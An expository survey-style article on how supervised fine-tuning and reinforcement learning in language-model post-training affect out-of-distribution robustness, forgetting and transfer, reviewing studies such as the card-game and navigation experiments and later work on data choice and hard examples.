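# Specialization and out-of-distribution robustness in the post-training of large language models

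## What post-training changes and how the trade-off is measured

A large language model acquires most of its abilities in pretraining, where it learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across a large body of text. Post-training is the further training that makes the model useful, for example by teaching it to answer questions instead of continuing them, follow instructions, solve mathematics problems and write programs that run. This usually improves the model on the tasks the training covers, but it can make the model worse at altered versions of those tasks, at unrelated tasks, and at things it previously did well. Researchers disagree about how large this loss is, what causes it, and how much of it results from badly chosen settings.

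*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) shows the effect of post-training by comparing two models' continuations of the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". Llama 3.1 405B Base, a pretrained model from Meta, gives George W. Bush's name and then continues with the governor of Florida, an executive order and some facts about the calendar. Tülu 3 405B, a post-trained model with a fully published recipe, gives the name and the dates of his two terms, then stops. Both models had the fact, but post-training changed which continuation was likely.

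Here, "base model" means the model as it was before the stage of training under discussion, so a model that has gone through one stage of post-training is the base model for the next.

Most post-training recipes elaborate on the one OpenAI used to turn GPT-3 into InstructGPT, described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022). OpenAI first trained GPT-3 to imitate human-written answers, using about 13,000 prompts, and then applied reinforcement learning on 31,000 prompts, with rewards from a second model trained on human rankings of answers. Later recipes have mostly kept this order but changed the proportions. By Lambert's account, Tülu 3 used about a million examples for imitation and about a million preference pairs, followed by a small reinforcement learning run on some 10,000 prompts. Reinforcement learning made up a far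 larger share of DeepSeek-R1's training.

### Imitation and reinforcement

Imitation goes by the name of supervised fine-tuning (SFT). Reinforcement learning (RL) trains the model on answers that it produces itself. Both treat the model as a policy, π, which assigns a probability to every possible answer y to a prompt x. Here are the two losses that training tries to make small:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim \mathcal{D}}\Big[\sum_{t}\log \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\Big]$$

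$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{RL}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim \mathcal{D},\; y\sim \pi}\Big[A(x,y)\sum_{t}\log \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\Big]$$

Both losses contain the same sum, which gives the log-probability of the answer y by adding the log-probabilities of its tokens, each conditional on the prompt and the tokens before it. The losses differ in where y comes from and in the factor A.

In SFT the answer comes from a fixed dataset 𝒟, and the model is trained to make that answer more probable. A token to which the model gives probability 0.9 adds about 0.1 to the loss, while a token to which it gives 0.01 adds about 4.6. Training therefore pushes the model hardest where the example differs most from what the model would have written. Because the loss depends only on the probability of the example answer, it doesn't reward a correct answer that is worded differently or reached by another route, and it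 doesn't penalize any particular wrong answer.

In RL, the answer is a rollout, a complete answer sampled from the model during training. The factor A, the advantage, measures how much better the rollout did than others for the same prompt. Training makes the rollout more probable when A is positive and less probable when A is negative. RL rewards any route to a good answer, including routes that no human demonstrator would have taken. But it cannot reward an answer that the model never samples, so RL on a task far beyond the model's ability teaches it nothing.

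Training on the current model's own rollouts is on-policy, and training on answers from another source is off-policy. Joshi, Srebro and Malach (2026), in *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain*, point out that SFT trains a model to continue partial answers from another source, but in use the model has to continue its own. A survey by Yu, Guo and colleagues (2026), *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models*, lists this mismatch among the known weaknesses of plain SFT, along with overfitting, limited generalization and damage to existing abilities. Joshi and colleagues dispute that these weaknesses are inherent to SFT.

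RL needs a reward for each rollout. InstructGPT's reward came from a learned model of human preference, which is at best a proxy. RL with verifiable rewards (RLVR) uses an automatic check instead. In Lambert's mathematics example, the model is asked for the sum of all primes below 20, and a program extracts the final answer and returns 1 if it is 77 and 0 otherwise. For code, the check runs the model's code against tests, such as whether a Fibonacci function returns 55 for the input 10.

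Experiments on this subject most often use GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization). For each prompt, GRPO samples a group of rollouts and computes each one's advantage by subtracting the group's mean reward and dividing by the group's standard deviation. Suppose the model samples eight answers to a problem and two are correct. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each correct answer gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. If only one answer had been correct, its advantage would have been +2.65. If all eight had been correct or all wrong, every advantage would be zero and the model would learn nothing from the prompt. For this reason, many developers keep only problems that the starting model solves between 20% and 80% of the time. GRPO also limits how far a single batch can move the probabilities, and many versions add a penalty for drifting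 away from a reference model.

### Measuring how far a model has moved

The usual measure of such drift is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For two probability distributions P and Q over the same outcomes,

$$\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,Q)=\sum_{y}P(y)\,\log\frac{P(y)}{Q(y)}.$$

The KL divergence between two distributions P and Q is zero when they are identical and positive otherwise. It is not a true distance, because swapping P and Q changes the value. Suppose a base model gives probability 0.5 to each of two phrasings of an answer, and training shifts these probabilities to 0.99 and 0.01. Then KL(base‖trained) is 1.61 and KL(trained‖base) is 0.64. The first is larger because it averages over what the base model would write, and half of that has become rare. The second averages over what the trained model writes, and the base model also gave nearly all of that a fairly high probability. Broadly,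 KL(base‖trained) is large when training has suppressed something the base model used to do, and KL(trained‖base) is large when the trained model does things the base model hardly ever did.

Papers call these directions "forward" and "reverse", but they apply the words to different pairs of distributions, which causes some confusion. Lambert uses them to compare the model with its training target. In that usage, SFT minimizes the forward KL, from the target data to the model, because the SFT loss differs from this divergence only by the entropy of the data, which training cannot change. RL with a drift penalty minimizes the reverse KL, from the model to a target distribution that favours high-reward answers. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) instead compares the model with its own starting point, so its forward KL is KL(base‖trained), computed on prompts from the new task. An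 SFT run can therefore lower Lambert's forward KL while raising the one in *RL's Razor*.

### Three meanings of "out-of-distribution"

Data are in-distribution (ID) if they come from the same kind of prompts and tasks as the training data. Everything else is out-of-distribution (OOD), and papers that report "OOD performance" may measure any of three things.

One measure is performance on a *changed task*, which is the training task with different rules or wording. Chu and colleagues used this measure in the experiment behind the slogan "SFT memorizes, RL generalizes". In the card game they devised, which Lambert describes, the model must combine the values of four cards with arithmetic operations to reach 24. The jack, queen and king all count as 10 during training, but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test. A model that has learned to read and apply the rule should cope with this change, unlike one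 that has learned that kings are worth 10.

*Transfer* is improvement on a different task. More than 96% of InstructGPT's training data was in English, yet Ouyang and colleagues found that the model could follow an instruction in French to write a story about a time-travelling frog, and could answer questions about computer code, where GPT-3 rarely complied without careful prompting. (It also had a habit of replying in English. The evidence here was a set of examples, with no measured rate.)

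*Retention* is how much of its earlier accuracy on other abilities a model keeps after training, and forgetting is the loss of that accuracy. Joshi and colleagues measure retention with nine categories of tests, including coding, general knowledge, mathematics, commonsense reasoning and the refusal of harmful requests. The model may already be familiar with this material, which is out-of-distribution only relative to the latest training data, and "robustness" is a slightly odd word for keeping these abilities. The same benchmark can measure both transfer and retention. For example, a rise in the model's mathematics score after training on chemistry is transfer, and a fall is forgetting.

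A model can do well on a changed task and still forget much of what it learned before. Joshi and colleagues reproduced an earlier experiment in which a model is trained by SFT first to answer chemistry questions (Science) and then to choose the right software tools and arguments for a request (ToolUse). The ToolUse test set is out-of-distribution because its examples differ from the training examples. The final model's score of 64.26% on it looks like a clear success, but the model had lost most of what it learned in the Science stage, and its general abilities had declined. Its OOD performance could therefore accurately be reported as good or poor, depending on which of these results is measured. Other settings for the ToolUse stage avoided the damage, so this run doesn't prove that SFT must cause forgetting.

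### Scoring gain against loss

Comparing post-training runs takes at least two numbers. The first is the gain, which is the model's accuracy on the trained task minus the base model's. The second is the change in average accuracy on earlier abilities, which is negative when the model forgets. There are several ways to choose a run using these two numbers, and they can lead to different choices.

The simplest way to choose among training runs is to take the one with the largest gain, and for a long time this was the usual method. Joshi and colleagues propose two alternatives. With a joint score, researchers add the gain to the change in earlier abilities and choose the run with the highest sum. With a forgetting budget, they set the largest acceptable drop in those abilities in advance, say 2 points, and choose the run with the largest gain among those that stay within it.

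Shenfeld and colleagues train dozens of models with each method under different settings and plot accuracy on the new task against accuracy on earlier ones. They then draw each method's Pareto frontier, the set of runs that no other run of that method beats on both. Comparing frontiers is fairer than comparing one run of each method, since a single bad setting can make a good method look bad. But a frontier shows only the best trade-off among the settings somebody tried, so the fairness of the comparison depends on how thorough the search was.

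The rules can give different results. In an invented example, a base model scores 40 on the new task and averages 70 on other tasks, and its developers try two settings.

| | New task | Elsewhere | Gain | Change elsewhere | Joint score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 40 | 70 | – | – | – |
| Run A | 70 | 61 | +30 | −9 | 21 |
| Run B | 69 | 69.5 | +29 | −0.5 | 28.5 |

Run A wins by one point on gain alone. Run B wins on the joint score and under a forgetting budget of 2 points. Under a budget of 10 points, run A would be eligible and would win. Both runs lie on the frontier, because A is better on the new task and B is better elsewhere. A third run with scores of 65 and 60 would not be on the frontier, because A beats it on both.

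Although run B looks like the obvious choice here, choosing the run with the highest joint score does not always protect earlier abilities. A run with a gain of 50 and a loss of 15 would have a joint score of 35, well above B's. The joint score gives a point gained on one task the same weight as a point lost from the average over all the earlier abilities, and a developer may well disagree with that weighting. The average can also hide which abilities declined. With nine categories, an average loss of 9 points could mean that every category fell by 9, or that one fell by 81 and the other eight did not change.

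Small test sets also add noise. The ToolUse test has 97 examples, so each example accounts for about one percentage point of the score. On a test of that size, run A's lead over run B would be a difference of one correct answer.

A drop in score is also hard to interpret. Joshi and colleagues found most of the decline on tests where the model has to produce something, such as a program or a worked solution, while scores on tests with fixed answer options stayed comparatively stable. The model may have lost the knowledge, or it may still have it but no longer reliably write it out in the form the test requires. They suggest separating these possibilities by testing the same ability in both ways. This seems right, but few of the published comparisons do it.

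### Where the problem comes from

Researchers knew about forgetting long before language models existed. Shenfeld and colleagues cite McCloskey and Cohen's 1989 work on "catastrophic interference" in connectionist networks, the neural networks of the day, which lost what they had learned when they learned something new. By 1999, when French wrote about the problem, it had its current name, catastrophic forgetting.

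When Ouyang and colleagues trained InstructGPT with RL, its scores fell below GPT-3's on several public benchmarks for reading comprehension (SQuAD and DROP), commonsense reasoning (HellaSwag) and French-to-English translation. They called this trade-off an "alignment tax", because the model lost some ability as it was trained to do what users want. To reduce it, they mixed the RL updates with further updates on pretraining text. This made the declines smaller on every dataset and raised the HellaSwag score above GPT-3's, though scores on DROP, SQuAD and translation were still lower. Strengthening the penalty for drift worked less well, because it reduced reward considerably and never fully restored performance on SQuAD and DROP.

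People still preferred the largest InstructGPT to GPT-3 in about 85% of comparisons. InstructGPT's instruction-following transferred to French, so it could write a story in French on request, but it lost some of GPT-3's ability to translate French.

In *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution*, Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022) offered a mechanism for changed-task loss in image classifiers. They compared full fine-tuning, which updates every parameter of a pretrained network, with linear probing. Linear probing freezes the network's features, the internal quantities it computes from an image, and trains only the final layer, which turns those features into a label. Over ten datasets, fine-tuning averaged 85% accuracy in-distribution and probing averaged 83%. On shifted versions of the data, such as sketches in place of photographs, fine-tuning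 averaged 59% and probing 66%.

Their explanation is that fine-tuning changes the features only in the directions that the training data cover. Let a toy network have two inputs and one feature, and let the correct output be twice the first input plus twice the second. Pretraining has found a good feature, the plain sum of the inputs, and all that remains is to learn the factor of 2. In the training data, however, the second input is always zero. Linear probing leaves the feature alone, learns the factor 2, and is right everywhere. Fine-tuning from a final layer that starts at zero adjusts both parts at once. It raises the weight on the first input inside the feature to about 1.6 and the final factor to about 1.25, which multiply to 2, so every training example comes out right. But no training example ever touched the weight on the second input, which is still 1, and the network now multiplies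 that input by 1.25 where it should multiply by 2. (The numbers are invented; the calculation follows Kumar and colleagues' linear model.)

The effect appeared when the pretrained features were good and the shift was large. With poorer features, or with a test set very close to the training data, fine-tuning did as well as probing or better on the shifted data too. Much of the harm came from the untrained final layer. When Kumar and colleagues trained that layer first and then fine-tuned everything, the network beat ordinary fine-tuning by about 1 point in-distribution and 10 points out-of-distribution. Language models normally enter post-training with a final layer that pretraining has already fitted, so this source of distortion is probably much weaker in them. Training can still leave a model correct on all its training examples while disturbing the relation between those examples and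 other inputs, and this more general lesson carries over better to language models.

Models with higher ID accuracy usually have higher OOD accuracy too, so a trade-off between the two is not the normal case. *Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) compared ID and OOD accuracy across a wide range of image models and shifts and found that they were strongly correlated. The correlation held across architectures, settings, amounts of data and lengths of training, but it was weaker for some synthetic image corruptions and for one dataset of tissue slides.

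A low OOD score alone is therefore poor evidence of a trade-off, since the run may simply be worse at the task. To show that specialization reduces OOD performance, an experiment has to produce a run that does better in-distribution and worse out-of-distribution than some alternative from the same starting point, as Kumar and colleagues did. The correlation that Miller and colleagues found concerns changed versions of one task, so it doesn't imply that a model retains its older abilities, which can decline while the model keeps improving at its new task and variations of it.

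## Does SFT memorize and RL generalize?

The claim that SFT memorizes while RL generalizes comes from an experiment by Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025), reported in *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*. They took a partly trained model, continued training it with either RL or more SFT, using about the same amount of compute, and tested the resulting models under rules absent from training. RL raised the scores, while SFT lowered them, in one case from about 81% to 1%. Other groups have since repeated the experiment or run similar ones that train on mathematics and test on other subjects. They usually get the same result with the same kind of training data, but a different result when they change the SFT examples, so the dispute is now mostly about data.

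### The card game and the navigation task

In the card game, GeneralPoints, the model has to make 24 from four cards, using each card once. The jack, queen and king all count as 10 in training, but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test. The prompt always states the current values. Suppose the hand is an ace, a three, a king and a six. Under the training rule, 3 × 10 − 6 × 1 = 24 is a solution. Under the test rule, the king is worth 13, so the same expression equals 33, and a correct answer is (13 − 6 + 1) × 3 = 24.

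The navigation task, V-IRL, uses real streets. The model gets written directions, such as turning right to face northwest and walking until a certain restaurant appears on the left, and must choose an action at each point along the route. In training it names its turns by compass direction, but the test prompt allows only "left", "right", "slightly left" and "slightly right". Both tasks have a text version and a version where the model must read the cards or landmarks from images.

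The model, Meta's Llama-3.2-Vision-11B, needed some SFT before RL could work. Without it, the model gave long, unstructured replies that earned no reward (in one case it began writing a Python program to search for the equation). After this initial SFT, Chu and colleagues continued with either SFT or RL, always on a single rule. The SFT examples paired each prompt with an expert's correct answer. The RL runs used PPO, the algorithm from which GRPO derives, and a verifier that returned feedback on each wrong answer. The model could then try again, up to five times per hand.

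| Test under the new rule | Shared start | After more SFT | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card game, text | 11.5% | 3.4% | 15.0% |
| Card game, images | 11.2% | 5.6% | 14.2% |
| Navigation, text | 80.8% | 1.3% | 91.8% |
| Navigation, images | 35.7% | 2.5% | 45.0% |

The card-game figures give the share of hands solved, and the navigation figures give the share of single steps that were right. Changes in appearance had a similar effect. When the model was trained on black suits and tested on red ones, RL raised its score from 23.6% to 41.2%, while SFT lowered it to 13.7%. When it was trained on routes in New York and tested on routes from around the world, RL raised its score from 16.7% to 77.8%, while SFT lowered it to 11.1%. This last test has only 18 routes, so SFT's decline is a single route (from three to two), but RL's rise to 14 is hard to attribute to chance.

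"Generalizes" overstates the result in the card game, where the RL-trained model still failed on 85% of hands. The gain also depended on retries. With the same compute, RL improved performance under the new rule by 5.99 points with ten attempts per hand, but by 0.48 points with one.

SFT's collapse in navigation is much more striking, but also a little suspicious. Choosing at random among the six permitted actions would score about 17%, so poor navigation alone doesn't explain a score of 1.3%. In one failure shown by Chu and colleagues, the directions say to turn right to face northwest and the permitted turns are left and right, but the model answers "northwest", which is the correct turn in the old rule's vocabulary.

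To check whether their SFT data was the cause, Chu and colleagues tried SFT on more varied material, including wrong attempts and the verifier's comments. Performance under the new rule still fell, and they concluded that memorization comes from SFT itself. However, only the attempts varied, and the face cards were still worth 10 in every example.

### Models that ignore the rule

*Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* (Lin, Sang and colleagues, 2025) starts from that constant rule. If every training prompt has the same sentence about face cards, the model can predict the example answers just as well without reading it. SFT then teaches the model to go directly from cards to equation and ignore the sentence. Lin and colleagues call this the frozen-prompt hypothesis. They tested it with Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on the card game and on Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes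 boxes onto targets. The Sokoban training prompts used the names up, down, left and right for the moves, and the test prompts replaced these with numbers, letters or arbitrary symbols.

Their first measurement separates obeying the rule from solving the problem. They count a Sokoban answer as valid if it is one of the moves that the prompt allows, whether or not it is a good move. A card-game answer is valid if it gives the face cards their stated values and forms a legal equation. Validity began high and fell quickly as SFT went on. So the models could follow an unfamiliar rule before training, and SFT taught them to stop. (Success under new rules rose briefly before it collapsed, which makes the choice of checkpoint important.)

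Lin and colleagues then built a "fake environment", where the prompt gives the new rule but the scoring program applies the old one. With the hand above, the prompt would give the king a value of 13, but the program would accept 3 × 10 − 6 × 1. A model that follows the prompt should fail, while one that ignores it should do as well as in training. In Sokoban, Qwen scored 98% on the training task, 0% with renamed moves and 93% in the fake environment. Llama scored 92%, 0% and 90%. In the card game, Llama scored 71% on the training rule, 0% with face cards worth 5 or 7, and 68% in the fake environment. These models had kept the skill but were still applying the old rule. Qwen was the exception in the card game. It scored 1% in the fake environment and still solved about a quarter of hands when face cards were worth 5 or 7.

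Lin and colleagues tried two fixes. First, they varied the prompts. In Sokoban, they replaced the four moves with random words in each example and explained the words in the prompt. In the card game, they trained with several different values for the face cards. Second, they gave the model chain-of-thought examples, which include the reasoning before the answer. The table shows Llama's success rates.

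| SFT data | Sokoban, moves renamed as numbers | Sokoban, two boxes instead of one | Cards, J = Q = K = 7 | Cards, J = 11, Q = 12, K = 13 | Cards, values of 14–19 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 0% | 30% | 0% | 0% | 2% |
| Answers only, varied prompts | 91% | 18% | 72% | 6% | 4% |
| Chain of thought | 43% | 58% | 93% | 86% | 80% |
| Chain of thought, varied prompts | 95% | 58% | 93% | 89% | 82% |
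| RL, for comparison | 28% | 5% | 83% | 76% | 65% |

Training on varied prompts gets the model to follow instructions that rename a move or change a card's value, but it doesn't help with harder puzzles. Chain-of-thought examples help with both, though in Sokoban the model still often fails on renamed moves. On the rule change that Chu and colleagues used, shown in the fourth column of results, varied prompts alone reach only 6%. That rule also makes the task harder, because the model must calculate with numbers above 10, which it never had to do in training. Frozen prompts therefore convincingly explain why a model answers "northwest", but only partly explain the result in the original card game.

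The comparison with RL in this table makes SFT look better than it should. The chain-of-thought examples came from another model, Qwen3-8B, which Lin and colleagues had first trained on the same tasks with RL, and they kept only its correct answers. SFT was therefore imitating the output of RL. Llama's own RL run in Sokoban also went poorly, reaching 43% on the training task itself, against 99% for SFT on chain of thought. Qwen's RL runs went better, but SFT with both repairs still led by 89% to 80% on the original rule change. Lin and colleagues picked each method's checkpoint by its average score over all these tests, which a developer who doesn't know the future rule can't do.

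Frozen prompts also don't explain why the RL runs in the experiment by Chu and colleagues improved under the new rule, since those runs had trained on one unchanging rule too. One possible explanation is that RL leaves a model closer to its starting point, as measured by KL divergence. Lin and colleagues tried to keep SFT models close to their starting point by penalizing drift. In Sokoban, the strongest penalty on parameter changes raised Llama's success rate with renamed moves to between 48% and 67%, but lowered its score on the training task by 15 points. In the card game, penalties of that strength ruined performance on the training task. Varying the prompts worked better and barely reduced training-task performance.

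### From mathematics to other subjects

A changed rule is a narrow test of generalization. Developers often train on mathematics because its answers are easy to check, and hope that the model will improve at other tasks too. Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, examined more than 20 published reasoning models. They found that models trained with RL usually improved on other tasks as well, while those trained with SFT often got worse at tasks that need little reasoning. Because the models also differed in many other ways, Huan and colleagues ran a controlled comparison, training Qwen3-14B-Base on the same mathematics questions either by SFT on correct solutions from the larger Qwen3-32B or by GRPO with a reward for correct answers.

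| Test | Base model | SFT | RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics (AIME 2024) | 13.0 | 52.0 | 55.7 |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA) | 42.6 | 55.9 | 57.7 |
| Programming (LiveCodeBench) | 29.7 | 21.9 | 40.6 |
| Planning (ACPBench) | 10.7 | 68.6 | 65.4 |
| Following instructions (IFEval) | 69.2 | 42.3 | 70.0 |
| Questions in conversation (CoQA) | 10.0 | 1.7 | 28.2 |
| Spotting false statements (HaluEval) | 35.7 | 2.3 | 40.7 |

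SFT nearly matched RL in mathematics and science, was slightly ahead in planning, and did worse in programming. On the four tests that need little reasoning, SFT lowered the average score from 45.7 to 21.1, while RL raised it to 53.2.

Huan and colleagues sum up such results in a transferability index. For a group of tests g, they average the relative gains and divide by the same average for mathematics:

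$$\mathrm{TI}_g = 100\times\frac{\Delta R_g}{\Delta R_{\text{math}}},\qquad \Delta R_g=\frac{1}{|g|}\sum_{b\in g}\frac{R_b^{\text{trained}}-R_b^{\text{base}}}{R_b^{\text{base}}}$$

The sign of the index is informative, but its size can mislead, so the raw scores are a better guide. A second SFT run, on solutions that Qwen3-32B generated without extended thinking, improved little in mathematics, but its index for other reasoning tasks is +741.5, compared with +79.6 for RL. Nearly all of that comes from the planning test, where a rise from 10.7 to 69.3 counts as a gain of 548%, which the small gain in mathematics then magnifies.

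HaluEval questions have yes-or-no answers, so a model that guessed would be right about half the time. The SFT model's score of 2.3 suggests that it mostly failed to give an answer the scoring program could recognize. This is a real defect, but it is different from losing knowledge.

Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, repeated the SFT half of this experiment with the same base model and their own 20,480 worked solutions. After one pass through the data, they saw much the same pattern, with large gains in mathematics, small ones in programming and science, and losses in following instructions. They then kept training for eight passes. Several scores outside mathematics fell at first, then recovered and finished above the base model's, at 55.1 against 37.5 in programming, 68.9 against 64.2 in following instructions, and 72.8 against 54.7 on HaluEval.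 This shows that SFT on mathematics need not cause the losses Huan and colleagues found, but not whether SFT or RL transfers better, because the comparison is with the base model and not with RL.

The choice of solutions made a large difference. Ren and colleagues trained the same model on four datasets under the same settings.

| SFT data | Mathematics (MATH500) | Programming | Science | Following instructions |
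|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 77.8 | 37.5 | 44.1 | 64.2 |
| Checked solutions with long reasoning | 95.1 | 55.1 | 63.3 | 68.9 |
| The same solutions, reasoning removed | 82.4 | 40.3 | 48.3 | 71.7 |
| NuminaMath, a public collection | 74.8 | 20.4 | 38.4 | 52.8 |
| Countdown, an arithmetic game, with long reasoning | 91.5 | 43.8 | 53.0 | 61.3 |

The NuminaMath solutions, which Ren and colleagues use as their example of low quality, made the model worse at everything in the table, including mathematics. Someone who had tried only this dataset could easily have blamed SFT. Training on Countdown, a number game much like GeneralPoints, improved programming and science more than training on a varied set of mathematics problems without the reasoning. The model probably transfers the habit of trying an approach, checking it and turning back, which SFT can teach only if the examples show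 it and the model is able to pick it up. Weaker models gained little or nothing from the same long solutions, and tended to copy their length.

### Giving SFT as many examples as RL

Huan and colleagues used the same questions for both methods, but RL provides more training data per question. With GRPO, a model might train on eight answers to each problem, some right and some wrong, while with SFT it usually trains on one. Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, matched the number of answers. They trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on about 17,000 mathematics problems, with eight rollouts for each, and tested it on twelve sets of questions from other fields. Its average score rose from 33.8 to 43.8. They then built SFT datasets of several sizes.

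- One correct solution for nearly every problem, about 15,000 examples in all, matches RL by prompts.
- About 39,000 correct solutions match the number of correct rollouts during the RL run, problem by problem.
- Adding about 98,000 incorrect solutions brings the total to 138,000 and matches all of RL's rollouts.

The solutions came from Qwen3-14B, which is a stronger model, from the RL-trained model itself, or from a mixture of the two.

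| Source of the SFT data | About 15,000 examples | About 138,000 examples |
|---|---|---|
| RL-trained model | 38.7 | 43.7 |
| 90% RL-trained model, 10% Qwen3-14B | 38.7 | 44.4 |
| Qwen3-14B | 34.9 | 36.7 |

With one solution per problem, every SFT run scored below RL's 43.8. The best run scored 40.1 and took 70% of its data from the RL-trained model. With 39,000 correct solutions the gap was small, and with 138,000 examples SFT scored 44.4. Hou and colleagues conclude from the last result that SFT can generalize better than RL, but a lead of 0.6 points is too small to support that. Each average has a standard error of about 0.4, which covers only the choice of test questions, and they didn't repeat the training runs. The result is best read as a tie, as is the result for a second model, Qwen3-8B-Base, where the best mixture scored 42.6 and RL scored 42.5.

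Training on more examples also takes more compute, so Hou and colleagues checked whether compute alone could explain the improvement. They repeated smaller datasets until the compute roughly matched, for example by training on the 39,000 correct solutions three times. General reasoning was worse than with the full set of different solutions.

Incorrect solutions can still demonstrate a good deal of sound reasoning, for example when the only slip comes near the end, which may explain why they help. When Hou and colleagues had two other models grade 10,000 incorrect solutions from each source, the graders judged the intermediate steps correct or mostly correct in 82% to 91% of cases. Replacing about 10,000 incorrect solutions with new correct ones made no real difference (43.4 against 43.7).

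Hou and colleagues think scale helps because larger datasets bring in rare methods. They used a language model to label the methods in each solution, and it found 138, from modular arithmetic to invariants, with a few very common and many rare. The data from the RL-trained model covered 101 methods with one solution per problem and 132 with eight. Some of that increase is automatic, because a method counts as covered only if it appears at least 100 times, which is easier in a larger dataset. In a more persuasive, controlled test, they left out solutions with rare methods, trained again, and counted the correct answers that used such methods on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. There were 40, compared with 108 after training on the ordinary data. So rare methods do carry over from mathematics to other subjects, though these counts don't show how much of the overall improvement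 they account for.

Hou and colleagues also prove a version of this for a one-layer transformer. Each question has K correct methods, one of which dominates the demonstrations. If a test question needs a method whose share of the demonstrations is at most 1/K, SFT gives the right answer a probability of at most one half. If the share is at least 1/log K, the error almost vanishes. RL learns every method equally well, but the proof gives it the exact average reward over all possible answers and starts it with equal attention to every method. RL's main difficulty in practice is that it can reward only the methods it happens to sample, and the theorem's assumptions remove that difficulty.

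Four of the twelve tests in the average account for nearly nine tenths of RL's improvement over the base model. On one of the four, MMLU-Pro, the base model scored 9.2%, about what guessing would give on questions with up to ten options. The model trained on 15,000 solutions from Qwen3-14B scored 1.1%, which is too far below guessing to be easily explained by lack of knowledge. MMLU-Pro and a variant of it make up about 70% of that model's deficit relative to RL. Much of what these experiments measure as general reasoning is therefore probably the ability to finish an answer in a form that the scoring program accepts. Users need that ability too, but a change of prompt or a few examples might provide it more easily than RL or 138,000 demonstrations.

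### Leaving out the hardest examples

RL and SFT also differ in the data they learn from. GRPO in effect trains only on problems of medium difficulty, where some sampled answers are correct and others are wrong, whereas SFT trains on every example. Lu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?*, asked whether this filter could explain RL's advantage. They worked with vision-language models, which take images as well as text, and had each model answer every training example eight times. They called an example easy if all eight answers were correct, hard if none was, and medium otherwise. Then they ran SFT on equal amounts of each.

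When Qwen2.5-VL-7B was trained to name the object in a photograph, hard examples raised its accuracy on ordinary photographs by 7.1 points but lowered it by 14.1 points on ImageNet-R, a set of drawings, sculptures and other renditions. Examples of medium difficulty raised accuracy by 7.3 points on ordinary photographs and by 1.4 points on ImageNet-R. Easy examples improved accuracy on photographs only a little but did not reduce it elsewhere.

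Lu and colleagues then removed the hard examples from a full dataset and trained on the rest. Over four tests with changed images or descriptions, the 7B model averaged 62.1%, compared with 57.6% for ordinary SFT and 59.5% for GRPO. When trained only on medium examples, which are closest to what GRPO learns from, it averaged 60.4%. The order was the same for the 3B model, but the differences were smaller. Most of the advantage over GRPO came from naming objects. In the other task, finding the part of an image that a phrase describes, the two methods were close, and GRPO was slightly ahead with the 3B model.

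A few hard examples are enough to reduce accuracy. They made up 13.5% of the object-naming data, and when Lu and colleagues mixed in 5%, accuracy on ImageNet-R fell by 3.7 points. Hard examples also produced much larger gradients, so each one changed the model more, as expected from the SFT loss. Some of them may also have been bad examples, because an answer counted as correct only if it matched the official label exactly. A model that used another reasonable name for an object would fail all eight times, and SFT would then train it on the label's particular wording.

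There is some evidence of the same effect in text. Hou and colleagues removed the problems that their model had never solved during RL, which cut the SFT data from about 15,000 examples to 10,000. General reasoning improved and mathematics stayed about the same. The evidence for mathematics is weaker than for images, and leaving out hard problems has a drawback, because the model has yet to learn them. Removing them lowered the 7B vision model's score on ordinary photographs by 2.3 points.

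### What the comparisons leave unequal

None of these experiments changes the training method and nothing else.

| Comparison | SFT learned from | RL learned from | Other differences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chu and colleagues | Expert answers, given at the first attempt | The model's own attempts, with comments and retries | Compute about equal |
| Lin and colleagues | Correct reasoning from an RL-trained model | The model's own attempts, after 10 steps of SFT | One RL run barely learned its task |
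| Huan and colleagues | Correct solutions from a larger model | The model's own attempts at the same questions | Number of solutions not matched |
| Hou and colleagues | Up to eight solutions per problem | Eight attempts per problem | The best SFT data required an RL run first |
| Lu and colleagues | One answer for each example, hard ones removed | Eight attempts at every example | RL processed eight times as many answers per step |

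These differences don't all favour the same side. In the card game, the RL runs practised with the verifier's feedback, and the test then allowed retries, which the expert answers had not prepared SFT for. But SFT still did badly in an extra run where Chu and colleagues included wrong attempts and comments in its training data, so the retries are not the main reason for its decline. Lu and colleagues gave SFT much less computation than RL. SFT finished 3.2 to 4.9 times faster, even counting the time spent sorting the examples, which makes its higher scores more impressive.

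How compute is counted matters more for Hou and colleagues, who matched the compute used for training updates but left out the compute used to produce the data. The SFT runs that equalled RL took all or most of their examples from a model that had already been through RL, and building the smaller datasets took up to 128 attempts per problem. A developer starting from scratch would have to run all of the RL training and then SFT as well. When the examples came only from a stronger model, as in the bottom row of their table, SFT scored 36.7 even with 138,000 examples, about seven points below RL.

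Software bugs can also make a comparison unequal. Yu and colleagues cite a case in which newer methods seemed to beat the standard approach, SFT followed by RL, until other researchers found bugs in the training framework. Once the bugs were fixed, the standard approach did best.

On this evidence, the slogan fairly describes SFT with one answer per prompt, a single fixed instruction and no written reasoning, but it does not describe SFT in general well. RL still has a practical advantage, because it generalized even with a fixed prompt and did not need a set of good solutions collected in advance.

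### Choosing demonstrations

For a developer who does use SFT, the easiest precaution is to vary every part of the prompt that might change in use, such as tool names, the output format or the task rules, and to make the correct answer depend on those changes. Rewording an instruction without changing its meaning isn't enough, because the model could still ignore it. The fake environment can also be used to test a finished model. The developer states a new rule and scores the answers by the old one. A high score suggests that the model is ignoring the new rule.

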